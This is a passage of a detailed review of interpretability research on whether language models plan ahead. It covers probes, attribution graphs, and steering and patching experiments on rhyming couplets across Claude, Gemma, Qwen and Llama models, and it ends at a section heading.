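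In the grammar task, the hidden states from the prompt mostly contained information about the next few tokens. Ten tokens later, the information had dropped to about a fifth of its starting value. In the path task, the prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model has to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On routes with two intermediate nodes, the hidden states from the prompt contained more information about the second node than the first. This would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal, but the second node may just be less uncertain. On routes with four intermediate nodes, the information stayed fairly high throughout.

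Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also looked for traces of routes the model did not take. Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, with no nodes in common. Among the cases the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct route by the information about the decoy:

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
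| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the model's processing of the prompt distinguishes a correct route it will not use from a decoy. The paper calls this branch awareness. It could arise without the model comparing the two routes and picking one. To find any route, the model may have to work out which nodes lead to the goal, and that would mark the nodes on both correct routes.

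### What the text alone gives away

Dong and colleagues tested properties of whole responses. They trained small nonlinear probes on the hidden states of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six things:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
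- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes beat random guessing on the four properties with fixed categories, and their predictions of length and number of steps correlated with the actual numbers. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though usually less well. Larger models gave better results than smaller ones in the same family. Models asked to estimate the length of their own responses did much worse than the probes.

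Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, at successive points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the overall aim. A simpler explanation is that they trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, and states from the middle of a response may be too different for the probes to classify accurately.

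Predicting features of a response from hidden states better than chance doesn't show that the model has planned any of the response, because someone who had seen only the prompt could also beat chance. For example, a question about why oceans matter is likely to get a longer response than a request for a date, and a story that opens beside a pond is more likely than most to introduce a frog.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made the comparison with text directly. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, all from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model, gpt-6-sol, picked out 23,355 important events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or a combination of these. In a check on 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted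 92% of the events.

The researchers used linear probes on the hidden states at the end of each event to predict the types of the events still to come. They also trained the same kind of probe on a separate model's embeddings of the story so far. One version embedded the whole text at once, and another averaged the embeddings of its parts. The scores are average precision, which reaches 1 when a probe ranks every event of a given type above all the others.

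| Model | Gain over base rates, next event | Gain over the better text predictor, next event | Events ahead with a significant gain over base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.229 | 0.090 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.213 | 0.041 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.282 | 0.081 | 1–9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.190 | 0.081 | 1–4 and 6 |

From the second event onwards, no model's hidden states significantly beat both text predictors, although Gemma's beat base rates up to nine events ahead. Much of the apparent foresight may therefore come from the kind of story the model has already written. For instance, a story that already has many quarrels will probably have more.

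The advantage for the next event is better evidence that hidden states contain something extra, and it appeared in all four models. Even this advantage depends on the choice of text predictor. Jung and colleagues point out that their embeddings may not make all the information in the text available to a linear probe, so a stronger text predictor might remove the advantage.

They also cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) on how far ahead such information extends while a model writes out its reasoning step by step. They take that work and the path-finding study together to suggest that the range depends on the task.

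### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Dong and colleagues left open whether the information they decoded influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen took up this question for the animal stories. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to the original finding. (F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.) Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored nearly 0.6, and the other Qwen3 models scored below 0.5.

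They then paired each prompt with a second one that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the first prompt's hidden state at the last token with the second prompt's. If the probe had found the model's choice of animal, the story should have introduced the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The replacement worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen3 models.

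This is strong evidence that the last token of the prompt does not determine the animal by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model had made no choice, because the original first sentence was still in place and later positions could attend to it. The same result could occur if the choice were spread over several positions, or if the model had stored no choice and picked a suitable animal from the first sentence when it had to name one.

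Jung and colleagues tried to influence events by steering. At every step of a story, they added the direction their probe used to predict changes between characters to OLMo's hidden states, or subtracted it. At the two highest strengths, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. Steering had no comparable effect on Gemma, although a probe could predict its next event about as well. Because the steering continued throughout the story, the OLMo result shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model stores a coming event in advance and uses it later.

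Couplets show a similar mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Ma and Rui could read the rhyme word with probes at the line break in the largest model of each of the three model families they studied, but replacing the hidden state there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

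## The rhyming couplet study of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started with a word the model had already written and traced back to what had caused it, which is the opposite direction from a probe. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model, and built an attribution graph for "rabbit", the last word of the carrot couplet.

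The attribution graph led back from "rabbit" to an important group of features at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, in which case features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would both have been active at "starving" and would together have raised the logit of "rabbit" there.

### The path from the line break to "rabbit"

Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These rhyme features activate features for possible last words for the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At "starving", the "rabbit" features activate "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

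| Link | Position | How the influence travels |
|---|---|---|
| "it" to the rhyme features | From "it" to the line break | Through attention |
| Rhyme features to "rabbit" and "habit" | At the line break | Along the residual stream |
| "Rabbit" to "say rabbit" | From the line break to "starving" | Through attention |
| "Say rabbit" to the logit of "rabbit" | At "starving" | Direct logit contribution |

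Only the last link is a direct logit contribution, so direct logit attribution would miss the features at the line break.

Some features that are active just before "rabbit" directly lower its logit. Lindsey and colleagues found one in a late layer whose decoder vector does this while raising the logits of "ra" and "bit". They often saw similar late features for other words and suspect that these moderate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

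The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab". These features are consistent with the two candidates, which both rhyme with "grab it" on two syllables.

### Changing the features at the line break

To test this path in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, injected others, and measured the probability of each possible last word. The interventions strongly changed which last word was likely. The researchers did not resample the line in these first tests, so the effect must have reached the last word through attention, not through changes to the earlier words.

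They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, which they had found playing the same planning role in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere predictably did nothing. The result for "green" is more informative, because if the feature simply made the model more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, adding it at "like" or "starving" should have worked at least as well as adding it at the line break. The model seems to get its ending specifically from the line break.

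The model may use line breaks this way outside verse too. Lindsey and colleagues often saw it store important information at line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks between a user's harmful request and the model's reply.

To test whether the planned word also affected the words before it, the researchers built a second graph, this time for "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which are typically active just before phrases such as "like a", and these led to "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to a phrase that suited "habit", as in the line with "a powerful habit". In this couplet, the features at the line break influenced both the last word and at least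 one word before it.

The researchers also repeated their interventions while letting the model write the whole second line afresh, with 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word appeared. With that many samples, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The model changed the structure of its lines to reach the new endings. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for large changes in this couplet, although a large sample from one couplet can't show how other couplets behave.

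### Injecting "rabbit" and "green" into other poems

For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" feature or the "green" feature. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. These are some of the lines they printed as successes:

| First line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
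| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

If the researchers generated one line per word for each poem, 70% means 35 successes in 50 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 81%. This interval is wide, but few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" without the injection, so the effect is clearly real.

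One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". This may be a mistake in the table, or the researchers may have counted close synonyms, in which case the rate for the exact word is below 70%. The line also suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. If so, the model may sometimes plan a meaning and choose the exact word later.

### Whether the carrot explains the rabbit

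The word "carrot" alone might explain the "rabbit" features, but not the "habit" features, because carrots are unrelated to habits. The presence of the "habit" features at the line break, together with the links from the rhyme features, suggests that the model was activating words because they rhyme with "grab it". The word "carrot" may still have made the model favor "rabbit" over "habit", which would be compatible with planning, since a good ending should fit the first line.

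A more serious alternative is that the model stores only a topic at the line break. It might represent that the poem is about a rabbit, write a line on that theme, and select a rhyme only when it reaches the end. The "green" injections are good evidence against this, because the injected feature acted much more like an instruction for how to end the line than like a topic. If "green" had been only a topic, the model should have written about something green and still ended with a rhyme for "light" or "fall". Instead, it ended the line with "green", which didn't rhyme. It did this even in the poem about the bot, where "green" hardly fits the subject.

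The injections also show that this mechanism isn't limited to the word "rabbit" or to first lines that mention carrots. But they can't show what the model does without intervention. A strong artificial signal might act through a pathway the model rarely uses, or override a rhyme the model would normally have chosen at the end of the line. The broken rhymes are a sign of this, because the planned word normally has to rhyme with the first line.

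Suppressing the model's own "rabbit" features is closer to testing its normal behavior, since those features were active before the intervention. But the researchers usually set features to negative values, which pushes against a word more strongly than setting them to zero would. The result shows that these features can control the ending, but not how much the model relied on them at their normal strength.

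Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model was doing more than predicting its own output, because it considered several endings and they could change the line by steering the model towards one of them. "Considered" may be too strong, since the rhyme features could activate every suitable word at once and the model could use the most strongly activated one without comparing possible lines. The researchers doubt that a fixed set of features, one for each possible plan, could account for more complex plans.

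### How often this happens

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words. The second explanation is plausible because the transcoder, even with 30 million features, still has reconstruction error.

The injections worked more often than this, in 70% of cases. If the two sets of poems are comparable, the model must have followed an injected word in some poems where the researchers would have found no plan of its own. The model's ability to use an ending represented at the line break therefore doesn't show that it routinely puts one there.

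Lindsey and colleagues selected the examples they published, which is another reason for caution. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. However, they chose the feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, which made it harder to fit their interpretation to the results.

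Outside researchers can explore an interactive version of the graph but can't repeat the experiments, because Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder. *What's the plan?* calls the work a qualitative study and proposes simpler tests that others can run on open models.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic researchers later studied the carrot couplet in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different tool called a natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It consists of two language models, one that turns an activation vector into a short text and one that turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original vector accurately, and the rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

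At the line break, the text described a humorous verse about a rabbit and suggested several endings containing "rabbit". Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, presents this as showing that Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme ahead of time. The text alone supports that conclusion less strongly, because it also contained false claims, including that the last word so far was "rabbit", which makes it hard to tell a planned ending from a topic. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out more generally that training doesn't require the text to describe the model's thoughts accurately.

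Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the text by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both versions back into vectors. The difference between these vectors, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the model's own vector $h$ at the line break, and nowhere else:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

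Here $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of $h$. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which were about equally frequent, although neither rhymes with "grab it". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The steering had a real but inconsistent effect. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, and the researchers describe the steering as successful only about half the time. Some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Adding a vector half as long as the original is also a large change, so the objection about strong artificial signals applies here too.

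A gentler test gave different results in the two models. The researchers replaced the whole vector at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited text and scaled to the original vector's length. Claude 3.5 Haiku then consistently wrote "mouse" when they did this at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original study's finding about where the plan is, without relying on the transcoder or an unusually large vector.

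In Opus 4.6, the same replacement changed nothing. The plan may matter most at another layer, or the model may spread it over several tokens. The rebuilt vector may also have lost important information. For now, the evidence that a plan at the line break controls the ending is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for Opus 4.6.

### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for planned rhymes with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens but first multiplies the middle-layer vector by a matrix that estimates how the later layers would usually transform it:

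$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over a thousand passages and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens therefore includes typical indirect effects, including effects on later words through attention. This makes it better suited to finding plans than a measure of direct contributions at one position.

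The researchers tested whether each lens could detect the upcoming rhyme word at the line break in a set of poetry prompts. The Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens, while the tuned lens detected almost none of the rhyme words. The tuned lens is trained to predict the next token, which at a line break gives little information about the rhyme.

The Jacobian lens and the natural language autoencoder also broadly agree about the carrot couplet. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator four claims about how Opus 4.6 planned the couplet, and it scored about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder. However, the correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder study, so the test measures whether the tools agree more than it confirms that Opus 4.6 planned the couplet this way.

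In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues changed the rhyme as well as reading it. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the model's activations, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. Where the model had written "coming", it now predicted "morning", and the line ended in "morning light".

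The change from "coming" to "morning" is an example of a later word shaping the one before it, and both versions keep the rhyme with "night", but this is only one couplet. The researchers ran a larger test of such exchanges on 50 factual questions, none involving rhymes, and got the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. They made the exchange at every token position, so the couplet experiment shows that a representation of the rhyme influenced the word before it, but not that the model had stored the rhyme at the line break.

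## Where open models hold the coming rhyme

Researchers outside Anthropic can run similar experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The most direct test is to change a model's activations before it starts the second line and see whether the line then ends on a different rhyme. The two obvious places to do this are the last word of the first line, which has the sound the model must match, and the line break after it, where changing features altered the ending in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

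### Steering towards another rhyme

*What's the plan?* covers 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". They used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

To steer from family $A$ to family $B$, they averaged the activations at one token over the lines of each family and took the difference:

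$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

They added $v$ to the residual stream at that one token, in one layer, and let the model write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, steering towards "-ight" changed the second line's last word from "sing" to "light". They sampled 50 second lines for each test line, for a total of 1,000 couplets per pair of rhyme families.

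Steering on the last word of the first line worked in nearly every model, usually in the early layers. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. The main exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. The rates are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer and position with the largest effect for each model and pair of rhyme families.

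Steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, where it worked in the middle layers. The effect was a little weaker than that of steering on the first line's last word. The paper attributes this to some information about the old rhyme still reaching the second line directly from that word, which steering on the line break doesn't change.

An autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-9B fits this result. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B is not noticeably active on line breaks. On one prompt ending in "weep", the researchers steered Gemma at the line break with the difference between the decoder vectors of the "night" feature and a feature for "-eep" words. The model switched to an "-ight"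 rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui used activation patching, which inserts a vector from a real run instead of an average. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line, here "and hoped that". One successful result of patching the vector from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt was "and hoped that someone would appear".

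Including those three words makes the test stricter. A patch at the line break can't succeed by changing the first word of the second line, because that word is already there.

The researchers tested 14 models with 20 samples per pair of prompts. This is how often some of them switched to the new rhyme when the patch replaced the vectors in all layers at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
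|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a patch at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded, although probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in both models. Patches at the opening words of the second line never changed the rhyme in any model.

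Patching one layer at a time shows at which layer the information moves. In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, a patch at the last word changes the rhyme but a patch at the line break doesn't. Around layer 30 of 62 this reverses, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. The effect at the line break peaks at layer 33, where 63% of lines take the new rhyme, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, and their rates ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the last word worked across all the layers, and patches at the line break didn't work at any layer.

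Several checks support the result. Inserting zeros, or a vector from a sentence about the weather, at the last word almost never produced the new rhyme. Patching the comma between the last word and the line break in Gemma-3-27B also had almost no effect, so the information goes to the line break specifically. Steering vectors led to the same conclusion as patches. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the line break in layers 30 to 40, 85% to 95% of lines took the new rhyme.

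### The attention heads that carry the rhyme

Only attention can move the rhyme from the last word to the line break, so Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads responsible. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and replaced several at once. Replacing the top three changed almost no rhymes, even though they put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing the top five changed 46% of the rhymes.

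Those replacements could include information that the heads had picked up from other tokens. A stricter method, path patching, excludes it in two steps:

1. The researchers run the original prompt with only the vector at the last word replaced, and record what the chosen heads write at the line break.
2. They run the original prompt again without that change, and insert the recorded outputs at the line break.

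With the same five heads, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when the whole vector was replaced at the best layer. The five heads therefore produced about 90% of the full effect, but this estimate is rough because there were so few prompts, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Random sets of heads never changed the rhyme, and neither did MLP layers in the simpler replacement test. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, where the handoff begins.

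In another experiment on Gemma-3-27B, *What's the plan?* reports that the model rhymed poorly when the researchers blocked attention to both the last word and the line break, but not when they blocked either one alone. When only the last word was blocked, its information presumably still reached the line break, since otherwise the line break would have had no rhyme to pass on. The line break is therefore a sufficient source of the rhyme in this model, but despite the handoff, the model can do without it.

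In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers looked at the next stage, in which the rhyme travels from the end of the first line into the second. They steered at the line break and found points in the second line where this changed the next word. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally continues its second line with "every trick", but under steering it prefers "sun and rain". They measured the difference between the logits of the first tokens of these two phrases:

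| Condition | Lead of "sun" over "every" |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.6 |
| Only the outputs of two attention heads replaced | 4.61 |
| Full steering | 5.48 |

Replacing the outputs of the two heads with their values under steering recovers $(4.61 + 2.6)/(5.48 + 2.6)$, or 89%, of the change. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. Both heads attend to the last word and the line break from every token of the second line, but they affect the next word only at some points, usually towards the end. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads copy into predictions of particular words. Most of the heads' effect is therefore indirect, and measuring only their direct contribution would miss it.

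### Which models use the line break

Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models. Gemma-2-9B uses the line break, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B do not.

Punctuation might also explain the difference between the models. The Qwen and Llama tokenisers merge a comma and a line break into one token, while Gemma's keeps them separate, so Gemma's line-break token does not also have to represent the comma. But the first lines printed in *What's the plan?* end without a comma, and steering on the line break still had little effect on Qwen and Llama in that paper. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's architecture or its training.

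Hanna and Ameisen steered individual features in the Qwen-3 models instead of whole vectors. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activations of the model's rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. If rhymes that match only in the vowel also count, the figures are up to 60% with steering and 80% without.

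The 40% probably understates how much the end of the first line controls the rhyme, because Hanna and Ameisen found rhyme features with a rule that they say misses a fair number of them. The average difference between two sets of lines captures whatever distinguishes the two rhymes, including parts that no known feature represents.

### Injections at the last token of the prompt

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku result in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using openly available cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early and never corrects it. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off at "And found a hidden passage", so the next word should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme, injected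 a feature for "around", and repeated this at each token of the prompt.

The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at almost every position but jumped to 0.457 at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B, a similar injection raised the probability of "that" to 0.777. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, described the last token as the planning site and the result as a replication.

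The last token of this prompt is a poor place to look for a plan, because the rhyme word comes immediately after it. An injection there can raise the word's logit through its direct contribution alone. That contribution is large in Gemma because Jacopin selected features whose decoder vectors point towards the embedding of a particular word, and Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

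Adding about 16.6 to the logit of "around" raises its probability from 0.00000005 to 0.457 if the other logits stay the same. A strong injection could do this in a model that had never represented "around" before. The same injection at the line break has no direct route to the rhyme at the end of the next line.

Jacopin corrected the paper in July 2026. The new version keeps the finding that the injection works at a single position, but reports that this position differs from the one in Claude and that the line break is inert in these two models.

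The correction also narrows other claims, including the conclusion that only transcoders could reveal planning. The paper had drawn that conclusion after six simpler methods, including patching, failed to make a chosen rhyme word the model's top prediction. It now limits the conclusion to the methods tested, which was necessary because average-difference steering has worked on rhyme families elsewhere. Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Part of the evidence is that Gemma produced no rhymes in ten couplets when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, but the unmodified model produced only two.

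### A stress test of the planning site

Jacopin's September 2026 follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, tests seven combinations of models and transcoders, using four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In each combination, the injection worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before it in the seventh.

The effects varied enormously in size. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, but stayed below 0.01 in all five Qwen3 combinations. In one of these, it rose more than fivefold, from 0.00000027 to 0.0000015, which would make no visible difference to the text. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting probabilities as well as ratios.

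A wider set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature gave the same result. The effect was detectable in 247 of them and peaked at the last token in all 247.

This agreement is weak evidence for or against planning, because random features behave similarly. Jacopin injected ten random features in each of three combinations and tracked the word each feature promotes most. That word rose most at the last token for 10 of the 10 features in Gemma, 9 of 10 in Llama and 6 of 10 in Qwen. So a sweep over positions is biased towards the last token. A feature in the model's last layer can only produce this result, because no later attention layer can carry its effect to another position.

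The chosen features had far larger effects than the random ones in Gemma and Llama. No random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003. The size of the effect therefore depends on the feature, but its location mostly reflects where any injection most influences the next word.

The suppression half of the experiment also has a problem, because the features Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the last token. Setting them to negative values added another push against the natural rhyme without removing anything the model was using. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the line break.

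Injections at line breaks, in any combination, had almost no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin also checked every active feature for signs of the coming rhyme and found no concentration of such features at line breaks. Both tests depend on decoder vectors that point towards rhyme words, so they could miss a plan in some other form.

### Letting the model write the whole line

Prompts that stop just before the rhyme leave the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a "composition-horizon" experiment, in which the prompt ends at the line break after the third line and the model has to write the whole fourth line. The injection at the line break now has several words to cross before it reaches the rhyme. There were 36 runs and 8,640 lines, a quarter of them with both suppression and injection:

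| Model (transcoder features) | Steered lines that open with the injected word | Steered lines that end in its rhyme | Unsteered lines that end in its rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (426,000) | 703 of 720 | 38 of 720 | 21 of 720 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2.5 million) | 366 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (524,000) | 470 of 540 | 4 of 540 | 0 of 540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (16,000 per layer) | 1 of 180 | 2 of 180 | 0 of 180 |

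The injected word usually became the first word of the line, as expected from its direct contribution, but did not influence the ending. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out," begins with the injected "around" but still rhymes with "about" from the prompt. The Qwen3 result is less informative because the injection barely affected even the first word.

The increase from 21 to 38 in the top row is misleading because some of those lines begin with "around" and then end with it or a rhyme for it. Among lines that don't contain "around", the number with the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin devised this recount after seeing the data, but the original count doesn't show convincing redirection either. The experiment could have detected redirection at a rate of about 1% to 6% of lines, depending on the combination, whereas the success rate in Claude 3.5 Haiku was 70%.

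The wrong features could have been injected, so a last experiment patches the line break in Gemma-2-2B without using features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the vectors at the line break in every layer with those from the other poem. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch. Gemma rhymes correctly in only about 28% of these lines, so even a perfect transfer would have produced a few hundred such cases, still far more than 11.

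The line-break vectors of the two poems differed, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. They therefore contain some information about the last word, but it has no detectable influence on the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in small models from three families. Jacopin's results are good evidence about models of this size, but they do not affect the claims about Claude and the larger Gemma models.

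### Looking the rhyme up later

The most serious objection to reading these results as planning is that an improvising model would also respond to a change at the last word of the first line. If the model attends to "fright" only when producing the rhyme, and researchers have made the vector there resemble "fear", it will rhyme with "fear" instead and write "appear".

This interpretation easily explains why steering on the last word works in nearly every model, including very small ones. It also explains why patching at that word still works in the late layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where later tokens seem to get the rhyme directly from it.

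There is direct evidence for late lookup in the Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen traced the rhyme word back through their feature graphs and found features that become active near the end of a line of verse. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end, and copy the rhyme from there. The researchers tested this account on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly:

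- Strengthening the near-end features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon.
- Reversing the near-end features reduced rhyming accuracy in the larger models from 100% to below 20%.
- Reversing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect.
- Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced accuracy, though less.

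Llama 3.2 has a similar mechanism. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a "phoneme mover head" that attends from the final token to the word that needs a rhyme and copies information about its sound. The researchers found the head by patching each component in turn. The words they decoded from its output sounded similar to the target word, but only some of the model's responses were true rhymes.

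Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless call their steering result forward planning, because a representation at the end of the first line causes the later rhyme. The result fits their definition, but it is also compatible with late lookup. The two descriptions differ on whether the model selects anything before it has to produce the word, and steering on the first line's last word can't show which is correct.

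Late lookup is a weaker explanation for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, which move information about the rhyme to the line break before starting the second line and then use it. If they looked up "fright" only when they needed the rhyme, patching the line break alone wouldn't make them rhyme with "fear". But the line break could still hold only a copy of the sound, in which case the model has prepared for the rhyme without choosing a word.

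Steering towards one of two words that rhyme with each other could distinguish these possibilities, because a copy of the sound would favor both equally. *What's the plan?* tested this with "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. The larger effect is hard to explain if the line break holds only a sound.

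The effect might still come from the topic. The researchers computed the vectors from a few first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so the "night" vector may have made the model write about darkness and then choose "night" because it fit the rhyme. The "green" injections in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model chose a specific word in advance. No published test on an open model has yet shown the same control over a single word by intervening at the line break.

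## Whether the words before a rhyme are chosen to fit it

Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme in nearly every open model, but this doesn't show how the model reaches the new rhyme. It might write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then pick whichever rhyming word suits the line so far. Or it might choose the earlier words so that a rhyme comes naturally, which would be backward planning.

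The two main studies of open models disagree about backward planning, in which a model chooses the words before a rhyme to fit it. *What's the plan?* reports it in all 23 models it tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The studies used different tests, but both included Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

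### Guessing the last word without the first line

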